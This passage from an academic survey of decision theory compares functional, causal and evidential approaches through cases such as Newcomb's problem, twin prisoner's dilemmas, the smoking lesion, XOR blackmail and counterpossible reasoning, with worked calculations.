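Natural selection also acts on whole policies, since it favors agents with higher total payoffs. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* simulates this with 10,000 agents, divided equally among those that follow FDT, those that follow CDT and those that always cooperate. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Before choosing, each agent sees a signal that correctly identifies its opponent's type 90%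 of the time. In each generation, 1% of the agents die and 1% reproduce, and agents with higher scores are more likely to reproduce.

The FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent, and otherwise defect. In the first generation they score an average of 6.8 a game, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for cooperators, and they eventually take over the population. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, the FDT agents always defect and have no advantage. They begin to win when it is right about 65% of the time.

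A short calculation shows why the threshold lies there. Suppose the unconditional cooperators have died out, and the FDT and CDT agents are equally numerous. An FDT agent sees a signal that its opponent follows FDT too. With a 65% signal, which errs equally often towards each of the other two types, the probability that this is true is about 0.79. If it is true, the opponent has a 65% chance of having read the agent correctly and so of cooperating. Cooperation is therefore worth

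0.21 × 1 + 0.79 × (0.65 × 7 + 0.35 × 1) ≈ 4.07

while defection is worth 4. With a 60% signal, the same sum gives 3.7, and the agent defects. So a noisy signal of similarity can support cooperation, but an agent has to allow for its own doubts about the opponent and for the opponent's doubts about it.

The simulation shows that agents who act on dependence can outcompete those who ignore it, but not how an agent could discover the dependence, because the programmer supplied it. The FDT agents assume from the start that two of them who see the same signal will make the same choice, and they know how accurate the signal is. No individual changes its theory in response to what it earns. The FDT agents also won when CDT agents began as a large majority, but only when random mutations kept adding new FDT agents. Without mutations, CDT agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

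### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a more general theory of learning from results. Its agent faces an endless series of choices. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick, so it doesn't need to define what would have happened if the agent had picked one of them.

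The agent learns from a large set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

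An auction meets both conditions. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's act and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up without limit, so even one that has failed eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its reward for long.

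Suppose this agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly with a predictor who always foresees its choice. On a scale where $1,001,000 counts as 1, one-boxing pays about 0.999 and two-boxing about 0.001. One hypothesis always recommends one-boxing and promises exactly what one-boxing pays. Since one-boxing always yields the promised reward, the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, and from some point on its own estimate must be at least 0.999. The agent also can't keep overestimating its reward, so it must earn that much on average, which requires it to one-box in almost every round.

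This result is cleaner than those for ordinary reinforcement learners, but it relies on one-boxing having a guaranteed payoff. The proof doesn't apply if the predictor responds to the agent's probability of one-boxing instead of its actual choice, because the payoff is then no longer guaranteed.

Learning theorists often judge an agent by its "regret", which is how far its reward falls short of what the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this standard with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the agent's probability of one-boxing. The reward for one-boxing is 1/4 + p/2, and the reward for two-boxing is p/4 higher. An agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because two-boxing would have earned it 1. An agent that always two-boxes has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising regret means choosing the policy that earns the least.

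Two of these agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves alone. But the proof uses specially chosen agents, which in most rounds cooperate without testing any hypotheses. In the occasional rounds when one agent tests its hypotheses, the other does whatever hurts it most. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises a large reward is therefore tested only against an opponent who defects, so it fails.

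If either agent ran its tests while the other was cooperating, it would discover that defection gets better results. Their cooperation therefore depends on a shared timetable for testing, and agents designed by different people would have no obvious reason to share one. The same theorem also allows pairs to settle on outcomes barely better than mutual defection. It shows that similar agents can cooperate while learning from results, which isn't possible under many learning rules, but it doesn't establish that they will cooperate.

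### Beliefs that survive their own results

An agent may also hold beliefs about what its choice affects and revise them as it sees results. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study when this corrects a mistake. The paper is about ordinary causes, but the difficulty it describes arises whenever an agent sees the result of only the act it takes.

Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that has performed a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as the belief predicts, so nobody has reason to reconsider. They call this a "steady state", meaning that the act is best according to the agent's beliefs and its results never change those beliefs. They contrast the tribe with a colonial governor who offers a bounty for dead cobras. People breed cobras to collect the money, the number of snakes goes up, and the governor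 has to admit that he was wrong.

An agent in Newcomb's problem can easily be in the tribe's position. Suppose the predictor looks only at eye colour and puts $1 million in the opaque box for everyone with brown eyes. A brown-eyed agent that believes the predictor is reading its decision procedure will one-box every day and find the million every day. Its results fit its belief, so it keeps giving up $1,000 that it could have taken as well. The opposite mistake is just as stable. An agent that believes the opaque box is always empty will take both boxes. If the predictor is forecasting the agent's choices, she will leave the box empty every day, and the agent will never learn that it could have had the million by one-boxing.

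Halpern and colleagues let their agents value information as well as immediate rewards, but this doesn't help an agent that is certain of a false theory, because such an agent expects to learn nothing from experiments. So they also consider an agent that thinks its theories may be incomplete. It gives each act some chance of producing a surprise, and it values being surprised. This gives it a reason to explore, but mainly when its familiar options give poor rewards. The brown-eyed agent, which gets a million every day, would have little reason to try anything else.

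Regular feedback may not produce stable beliefs either. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that chooses left or right and succeeds half the time with either. It considers only two theories. In one, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the other, the rates are reversed. If it keeps choosing right, it succeeds half the time, as the second theory predicts, so it switches to left. The same then happens with left, and the agent keeps switching back and forth forever. Similarly, an agent could collect data indefinitely without learning how its choice and a prediction are connected if none of its theories includes that connection.

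### Choices that happen only once

By choosing repeatedly, an agent could estimate *p*, the chance that its twin cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *q*, the chance that its twin cooperates if the agent defects. When the gap between them is large, as with 0.8 and 0.2, ten rounds of each act will usually reveal it. If both are near one half and the gap is only 0.001, the agent needs about two million rounds of each act to be reasonably sure that a gap exists. But mistakes about such small gaps cost little. With the standard payoffs and a gap of 0.002, an agent that wrongly defects loses only $1,000 a round.

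The approach has a much bigger problem with choices that an agent makes only once, because it has no past results to average. The guarantees that Oesterheld and colleagues prove are about the long run, and they don't limit how badly an agent does in any one round. Even repeated choices give the agent nothing to average if it can't observe the outcome it cares about, such as what a distant twin does.

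The natural reply is that an agent can practise on other problems first. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments. Training on a wide enough variety of predictors and copies might therefore give an agent a general skill that it could use on a predictor it meets only once. Kocurek's suggestion is also most promising when read this way, since a graph that succeeds in typical situations may succeed in a new one.

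The skill would be only as good as the training. Whoever writes a simulated predictor decides whether its forecasts depend on the agent's program or merely match the agent's choices, so the agent learns to apply the programmer's answer. Real predictors would supply evidence that doesn't come from a programmer, but the agent would still have to judge which of them resemble the one it now faces. If it groups together two predictors that work differently, its averages will be wrong for both, and its past earnings won't reveal the mistake.

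## Fifth approach: be uncertain about what kind of agent one is

An agent meeting its first predictor has no past results to average, but it may know a fair amount about itself. It can remember how it has chosen before, find out who built it or brought it up, and ask people who know it well. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and Kocurek each describe a way to replace FDT's impossible supposition with an ordinary one that the agent can use this knowledge to assess. Both are causal decision theorists who reject FDT's advice, but they doubt that FDT requires counterpossibles as often as its defenders think.

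Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose that a particular mathematical function returned something it doesn't return. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem". Some possible agents take one box and others take both, so both suppositions are possible. How a predictor treats each kind of agent is then an ordinary fact about the world.

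### Two readings of "my decision algorithm"

Kocurek traces the difficulty to an ambiguity. Suppose Ann has a sealed card with a rule printed on it, either "square the number" or "double the number", and it in fact says "square". What would be true if the rule on Ann's card turned 3 into 6? If "the rule on Ann's card" refers to squaring, the question is what would follow if 3 squared were 6, which is impossible. If it refers to whatever rule is on the card, then the card would say "double". Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings.

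"My decision algorithm" has the same two readings. Let *f* be an algorithm that returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem and *g* one that returns "two-box". For an agent that runs *f*, the *de re* question is what would happen if *f* returned "two-box", which is impossible. The *de dicto* question is what would happen if the agent's algorithm, whichever it is, returned "two-box". In that case the agent would be running *g* or some other algorithm that returns "two-box".

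Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* question is the right one for most people, because they can't see how their own minds reach decisions. He thinks it also gives the verdicts that functional decision theorists want. Suppose the predictor interviewed the agent yesterday, and her predictions from such interviews are correct 99% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. If the agent's algorithm returned "one-box", the predictor would have interviewed a one-boxer and probably filled the box. The expected payoffs are therefore the usual $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

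The agent can check this reasoning with ordinary evidence, such as the predictor's notes or her record with other people. It can also recognise the predictor who goes by eye colour. A blue-eyed agent would still have had blue eyes if it ran a different algorithm, so the predictor would have made the same forecast, and the agent should take both boxes.

### Whether the predictor changes too

This resembles FDT′, the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected. They rejected it because the agent would still need a counterpossible for forecasts of its actual function, *d*, to change along with the imagined act.

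The objection depends on describing the interviewer as a predictor of *d*. She is trying to predict the person in front of her, and she models *d* only because that person runs it. If the person had run another function, she would have modelled that one instead. This requires the past to be different but not the mathematics, so the objection doesn't defeat Schwarz and Kocurek here. However, the agent must imagine having had the other algorithm before the interview. If it imagines its algorithm changing just as it reaches for the boxes, the forecast stays the same and two-boxing yields $1,000 more.

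With a twin, the answer depends on why the two are alike. Suppose they are exact twins, and let *s* be the probability that, if the agent had been a different kind of agent, the difference would have come from something they share, such as their genes or upbringing. Their choices would then have changed together. If the difference had come from a book that only one of them read, the other's choice would have stayed the same. If both in fact cooperate, *p* is 1 and *q* is 1 − s. If both in fact defect, *p* is *s* and *q* is 0. Either way,

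p − q = s

so with the standard payoffs the agent should cooperate whenever *s* is above 0.001. Studies of how people with the same genes or upbringing come to differ would be evidence about *s*.

The objection does succeed when two agents arrive at the same algorithm independently. Suppose humans and a distant alien species have each developed the same decision procedure. If a human had run a different one, the aliens would still run theirs, so *s* is 0 and the human defects, whereas FDT recommends cooperating. An ordinary supposition would give FDT's result only if the human imagined the aliens switching too, and the human would need some reason to include them.

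Schwarz gives an example in which including other people who run the same algorithm looks like a mistake. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none and the man wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. If he instead supposes only that he is someone who chooses not to have children, because of something in his own life, his father's choice stays the same and he can avoid the misery. A reader objected that the father can't have faced the same choice, since the father's own existence didn't depend on that choice in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

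### An agent that has read its own code

The *de dicto* question is less useful to an agent that knows exactly which algorithm it runs. Kocurek states the condition under which the two readings coincide, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the particular function the agent actually runs, and let δ̂ stand for whichever function it runs. The condition is

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ recommends a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ recommends a) = 1

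where the double bar means "on the supposition that". In words, the agent is certain that it would still be running the same function, whatever output it supposes. Given some modest assumptions about how suppositions work, both readings then require the agent to imagine that function returning something else.

Few people meet this condition. Kocurek suggests that someone might meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or after becoming so convinced of a decision theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition is more reasonable for a program that can read its own source code. Like Ann after she has opened her card, such a program is sure which function it has but may still be unsure what that function returns.

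Even so, the agent must both know the code and hold that knowledge fixed when it supposes something false. People often don't hold their knowledge fixed. For example, someone who knows that it rained can still ask what she would have done on a dry day.

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor applies this to a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes act X. Given what the robot had observed, A could only have returned X. On one of Taylor's two proposals, "policy-dependent source code", if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been some other program B, and it would have seen B when it read its code. This avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. A robot that proves that A takes the $5 learns nothing about what would happen if it took the $10, because in that case it wouldn't be running A.

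Taylor's other proposal is that there is no fact about what would have happened. The agent uses whatever conditionals it can prove while it is unsure of its choice, so the problem of spurious proofs returns.

Policy-dependent source code requires a way to choose B. One commenter suggested a copy of A with a single exception for the present situation. Taylor accepts this as one version, but notes that a troll guarding a bridge might punish an agent for crossing because of such an exception. Another option is to choose the code the programmers would most probably have written. Abram Demski objected that this could lead the robot to imagine a very different world. Suppose it has learned over many trials that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. Programmers who built a robot that goes right despite this experience might live in a world where going right usually gives 100.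 The robot might then go right because of rewards that exist only in that world.

Taylor replied that it is stranger to imagine a perfect maximiser going right when left is obviously better. A robot that plans to go right should expect to discover that it isn't a perfect maximiser. This seems correct, but it doesn't tell the robot what it would get by going right. Taylor concedes that the imagined worlds may be problematically strange and that the theory isn't worked out. The theory also doesn't treat copies specially. Suppose two robots run A, and we imagine that one of them had run B instead. If the same programmers installed A in both, the other robot would probably have run B too, but if two teams wrote A independently, it would still be running A.

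*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent forget enough about itself for several choices to be consistent with what it still knows. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it has some probability of taking the $5. It then compares the possible probabilities and finds that zero is best. It handles predictors by replacing its function *f* with a similar function *f′* in "all subjunctively linked processes". This requires knowing which processes are linked, which is what the agent was trying to find out. The essay also leaves open how similar the two functions must be.

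### Supposing the impossible

An agent that does hold its code fixed has to evaluate counterpossibles. On the usual theory, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. An impossible A is true in no possible world, so the theory counts the conditional as true for every B, as Berto and colleagues explain in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2018). *Against Vacuism* answers that scientists reason with counterpossibles, and that some of these seem true and others false. Kocurek describes three kinds of theory that allow some counterpossibles to be false.

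One kind of account adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. In some of these worlds, *f* returns "two-box" both in the agent and in the predictor's copy, while in others it does so only in the agent. The agent has to decide which are more like the actual world. Preferring worlds where *f* behaves the same way everywhere, which may seem more orderly, doesn't help when an opponent's separately written program merely tends to agree with *f*. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* argues that the phrase "most similar" causes structural problems even for ordinary counterfactuals. An agent that could rank impossible worlds correctly would also already know what depends on its output.

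Another kind of theory relies on grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another without being caused by it. For example, a set exists because its members do. These theories add such facts to a causal graph, even when the facts couldn't have been otherwise, and the result is much like FDT's graph. Grounding gives a natural reason to draw an arrow from *f* to a predictor who runs *f*, since her copy returns what it does because *f* does. It offers less guidance about a stranger who merely reasons similarly, and the agent still has to find the graph.

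Kocurek prefers to explain counterpossibles as changes in what words mean, a view he developed with Ethan Jerzak. The claim "if 1 were prime, there would be five primes below ten" sounds true, and the same claim with "six" sounds false. A listener can imagine using "prime" to cover 1 as well and then count 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, without having to picture an impossible world. Of the three accounts, this one explains the most about how anyone could know whether a counterpossible is true, because people can reason about other uses of their words.

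An agent in Newcomb's problem could likewise let "*f*" name a function that returns "two-box", and look for a possible world that fits its description of the situation. If it keeps the sentence "the predictor's computer runs *f*" true, the computer runs the new function too, and the box is empty. If it keeps the computer as it actually is, the computer runs the old function, and the box is full. "*f* returns 'two-box'" is true in both cases. Kocurek says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, but he admits that in a sense the problem remains.

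### Whether the probabilities still add up

Schwarz worries that an impossible supposition leaves the agent with numbers that aren't probabilities. When the agent supposes that *f* returns "two-box", it presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise it couldn't calculate anything. But those axioms imply that *f* returns "one-box", so the agent assigns zero probability to something that follows from what it is certain of, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximisation from more basic principles, applies to FDT. The theorem assumes that suppositions keep probabilities coherent, so Schwarz's worry casts doubt on their claim.

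Kocurek replies that the laws of probability use the theorist's sense of "not", which may differ from the agent's. Suppose that a sentence and its negation both hold in the agent's impossible scenario. The agent gives each a probability of 1, so the probabilities add up to 2. But the theorist can consider whether the sentence holds in the scenario or fails to hold. It holds with probability 1 and fails to hold with probability 0, and these add up to 1, as the laws require. The theorist can therefore calculate expected utilities even when the agent's logic is unusual.

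This answers the charge of incoherence, but it hardly restricts what the agent may believe. An agent satisfies the laws whether it sets *p* at 0.99 and *q* at 0.01 or sets both at 0.5. The reply also doesn't answer another of Schwarz's questions, about how much else should change. If the agent supposes that its function returns "one-box" here, should it also suppose that it returns something different in other problems, such as when someone blackmails it? If so, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

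### Possibly being the predictor's simulation

A program that knows its source code may still not know which running copy of that code it is. If Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent before filling the box, the agent may be the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines what a causal decision theorist should do with this uncertainty.

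If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. With an even chance of each, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

as long as the simulated agent cares how much the real one receives. One-boxing comes out ahead if the chance of being the simulation is above about 0.001. No function has to return anything it doesn't return. The method also differs from FDT, in which the agent treats its choice as settling both the act and the prediction. Here each copy affects only one of them.

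Cooper and colleagues extend this to a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She flips a coin and, on heads, fills the box at random. On tails, she runs the simulation and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent must now estimate the probability that it is the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how. "Halfing" keeps the probability of tails at 1/2, because the agent would face the choice either way, and splits it equally between the two copies that exist on tails. This gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirding" counts the copies that could exist, one on heads and two on tails, and gives each a probability of 1/3.

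With a million dollars at stake, the agent takes one box either way. If the opaque box might hold only $2,500, the two methods disagree:

Halfing: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

Thirding: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $167

An agent planning in advance would expect $1,875 from one-boxing and $1,625 from two-boxing, so thirding agrees with the best plan. Cooper and colleagues cite a general result by Piccione and Rubinstein that a causal agent using a generalised form of thirding can always accept the best plan. The agent may also be able to accept worse plans.

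Cooper and colleagues then ask whether the method still works when nobody runs a simulation. In their example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to make the choice twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *x*, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

F(x) = 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, before each choice, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did and otherwise did the opposite. There would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. Cooper and colleagues find a suitable set of such beliefs whenever the dependence function F is smooth enough. If F jumps abruptly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind would let a causal agent accept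 the best plan.

But Dorothea had to know F before she could work out how many simulations to imagine. The method turns a belief about dependence into a belief about which copy one is, and doesn't explain how she could have arrived at F. It is more informative when the predictor really runs simulations, because the agent can investigate how many the predictor's computer runs. Even then, the method works only if the agent can't tell that it is the real agent. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear shoes of different colours. A twin who looks down knows which one she is, and if she gives no weight to being the other, she defects, even though their choices match as closely as before.

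Schwarz's essay describes a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. According to FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. A reader of the essay quoted a reply that the man might be only a hypothetical version of himself, whom the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His answer is convincing if the blackmailer has only thought briefly about what the man would do, since nobody then exists who could mistake himself for the man. It is less convincing if she has run a detailed simulation.

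Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even when nobody has simulated the agent, if the prediction will match whatever the agent does. The eye-colour predictor's forecasts also match most people's choices, so to exclude it, the test must require that the prediction would still match if the agent chose differently. To apply that test, the agent must already know whether the prediction depends on its choice.

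## Is correlation enough, or does dependence need a direction?

Evidential decision theorists think the agent needs only the conditional probabilities *p* and *q*. On their view, it doesn't need to know whether the prediction depends on its choice or matches it for some other reason. Functional decision theorists think an agent should disregard some correlations. If they are right, the agent must also learn which of the things that match its choice depend on its decision.

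The eye-colour predictor case can't settle whether correlation is enough, because an agent that knows the predictor's method and its own eye colour takes both boxes on either view. A useful test case needs a correlation that remains after the agent has accounted for everything it knows.

### The smoking lesion

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed the best-known candidate in 1980. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Smoking itself doesn't cause cancer, and 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer too. The agent can't observe whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

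Yudkowsky and Soares give their evidential agent, Eve, a model in which people smoke if and only if they have the lesion. Her calculation is then the same as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she refrains. A causal agent smokes, because smoking has no effect on the lesion.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either one-boxing and not smoking or two-boxing and smoking. In both, something the agent's choice can't affect determines whether the agent gets the million, and the agent decides only whether to take a sure thousand.

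Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should one-box and smoke. They point out that a causal agent would willingly commit to one-boxing before the predictor studies it, but would see no point in committing not to smoke. The predictor builds a model of the agent, and the lesion doesn't. The problems do differ in this way, but the difference is an ordinary causal one, since the early commitment changes what the predictor sees. Checking whether a causal agent would commit early wouldn't identify aliens who had independently arrived at the agent's decision procedure, because no commitment made on Earth would affect them.

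To apply FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares have the lesion change the agent's preferences, and with them which of two functions controls her act, because it can't change what a function returns on a given input. One function belongs to people who value smoking at $1,000, the other to people who value it at −$1, and the agent can't tell which she is running. Let *r* be her probability of having the lesion, and so of running the first function. Setting that function's output to "smoke" leaves *r* unchanged and gains her $1,000 if the function is in control, so smoking is better by $1,000 × *r*. This result depends on the graph having no arrow from the function's output to the cancer, which the agent knows only because the story stipulates it.

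### Knowing one's own motives

Ellery Eells and others replied that an evidential agent would smoke too, if she knew herself well enough. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Once the agent has noticed this desire, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the felt urge to smoke.

Suppose 500 people in 1,000 have the lesion. Of these, 450 feel an urge to smoke, as do 50 of the other 500. Among people with the urge, 80% smoke, and among people without it, 10% do, whether or not they have the lesion. About 81% of smokers then have the lesion, compared with 25% of non-smokers, so an agent who knows only this will refrain from smoking. But among people with the urge, 90% have the lesion whether they smoke or not. An agent who knows she has the urge expects $109,000 if she smokes and $108,000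 if she doesn't, so conditioning on that one extra fact about herself is enough to make her smoke.

The defence assumes that the lesion influences her choice only through things she can notice. If it also weakened her willpower or distorted how she weighed her reasons, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion after she had taken the urge into account. Critics have used models of step-by-step deliberation to argue that the defence fails. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that a better account of deliberation lets introspection break the correlation, though he doesn't claim that this makes the two theories agree in every case. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls the original problem ill-posed and repairs it by removing the agents' self-knowledge, so that they can't read their own source code and don't know their own utility function.

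The defence may also apply to Newcomb's problem, where it would lead an evidential agent to two-box. If the predictor bases her forecast on the agent's motives, an agent that knows its motives can work out the forecast, and its act provides no further evidence. An evidential theorist who wants to smoke and one-box therefore needs the defence to work for the lesion but not for the predictor.

Logical uncertainty could make that possible. An agent that knows its motives and its code but hasn't finished reasoning is unsure only about the result of a computation, which the predictor has already run. So *p* can be 0.99 and *q* 0.01 even given everything the agent knows about itself. The lesion hasn't run that computation, so the chance of cancer is the same for either output. An agent that conditions on its own output would then make the same choices as a functional agent in both problems, without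 a graph. This works only if the agent's uncertainty about its output comes entirely from unfinished reasoning, not from influences it hasn't noticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If Eve lived among evidential agents, none of them would smoke, and there would be no correlation. So her figures must come from people who decide differently from her, without her knowing it. An agent that estimates *p* and *q* by watching others can easily make the same mistake.

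Another evidential proposal reintroduces direction. *Egan and Agents* suggests that the agent look for a feature of its situation that matters to it and correlates with its acts but is causally independent of them. The agent then hypothetically holds this feature fixed to see whether EDT was misleading it. To find such a feature, the agent has to know what its acts cause. The test also treats the predictor's forecast the same way as the lesion, since the act causes neither.

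### Arrows that are hard to draw

Functional decision theorists have difficulties with lesions too. In James Joyce's Murder Lesion problem, an agent can shoot at a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which is worth −30. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0. Given that the agent shoots, she has the lesion with probability

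0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2/3

so an evidential agent values shooting at about −17 and refrains. If she instead keeps the probability at one in five, shooting is worth 2.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say the story doesn't determine what FDT recommends, because it doesn't specify how the lesion and the agent's reasoning together produce the act. They complete it by supposing that some people shoot or hold back whatever their reasoning concludes, and that the lesion affects which they do. When reasoning does control the act, the lesion has its original probability, so the agent should shoot. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't.

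In another of their cases, due to Andy Egan, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. If psychopathy is a condition that partly bypasses a person's reasoning, it resembles the murder lesion. But if being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do such things, the arrow runs from her decision function to her psychopathy, and she should refrain because she would be a psychopath if she pressed. Levinstein and Soares find the second reading more natural. Records of who presses such buttons could be the same on either reading, so an agent couldn't choose between the graphs from those records alone.

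### XOR blackmail

Levinstein and Soares prefer a case in which the agent may know herself perfectly. "XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and also predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if exactly one of these holds:

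- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she won't pay.

She receives the letter, which explains all this. An evidential agent pays because, given the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she does. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because whatever she knows about her motives, whether she has termites still follows from the letter and her act together.

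A functional agent refuses, because her decision affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. Let *t* be the probability of termites. Levinstein and Soares charge a payer $1,000 in every case, but she pays only if the letter comes, which for her happens only when the house is sound. The expected losses are therefore:

Payer: $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t)

Refuser: $1,000,000 × t

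Refusing is still better. Suppose there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and 1% of each group have termites. The payers lose $10,990,000 in total and the refusers lose $10,000,000. But among people who receive the letter, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000.

Before the letter arrives, the homeowner's disposition to pay is uncorrelated with the termites. Both affect whether the letter arrives, so they become correlated once she has seen it, just as rain and the sprinkler become correlated if we look only at mornings when the lawn is wet. An evidential agent who chose a policy before any letter came would also refuse to pay, without needing to know which way any dependence runs. The case counts against conditioning on everything one has observed, but it doesn't show that using conditional probabilities to make decisions is wrong.

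*EDT and the Ostrich* defends David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news instead of improving the outcome. It concedes that Newcomb's problem doesn't support the charge, because FDT one-boxes too, and offers a new counterexample that it claims improves on earlier ones.

### A proof instead of a letter

*Operationalizing FDT* describes a version in which the agent doesn't learn the crucial fact from an observation. Early in life, before it had thought about choosing policies in advance, the agent found a proof that exactly one of two things will happen: it will die soon, or it will set fire to $10. It also finds that burning the money isn't upstream of dying, even in the logical sense. The essay considers four responses:

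1. Reject the case as impossible.
2. Burn the money, because burning it is evidence of survival.
3. Keep the money, because the agent would have wanted to commit to this before it knew the proof.
4. Keep the money, because burning it doesn't bring about survival.

The first response starts from a problem with updating on observations. Suppose a fair coin determines whether someone is woken once, on heads, or twice, on tails, with no memory of any other waking. On one common view, she should consider tails twice as likely when she wakes. If she is an evidential agent, she also counts the results of both wakings when evaluating her decision to bet, so she doubles the weight of tails again and accepts odds of 4 to 1, when 2 to 1 would be right. According to the essay, FDT probably has the same problem, and neither kind of agent should update on observations. It is then hard to see how an agent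 could learn the strange fact about death and the $10 unless burning the money really helped explain its survival. Someone might reply that the right choice in a conceivable case shouldn't depend on whether the case turns out to be impossible.

The third and fourth responses recommend the same act, but only the fourth requires the agent to know the direction of dependence. Universal agreement that the agent should keep its money therefore wouldn't show that direction matters. The third response also has a weakness, because the agent never actually held that policy while it was ignorant of the proof.

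### Cutting arrows and forgetting facts

These disagreements affect how an agent should intervene on a logical graph. In ordinary causal reasoning, an agent sets an act by cutting the arrows into it and then conditioning on it. Anything downstream of the act is still in the future, so the agent hasn't observed it. In a logical graph, however, the agent may already have observed something downstream of its decision.

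Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why the direction of dependence matters. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and takes him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. Rescue is worth 1,000 to him and paying costs 1. He is now in town, and the driver cannot make him pay. His being in town depends on whether his algorithm pays, even though he can already see that he is there.

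*Operationalizing FDT* separates two choices: whether to cut the arrows into the decision, and whether to forget observations that lie downstream of it.

| | Remember downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Keep incoming arrows | Option 3 (ordinary EDT) | Option 4 |

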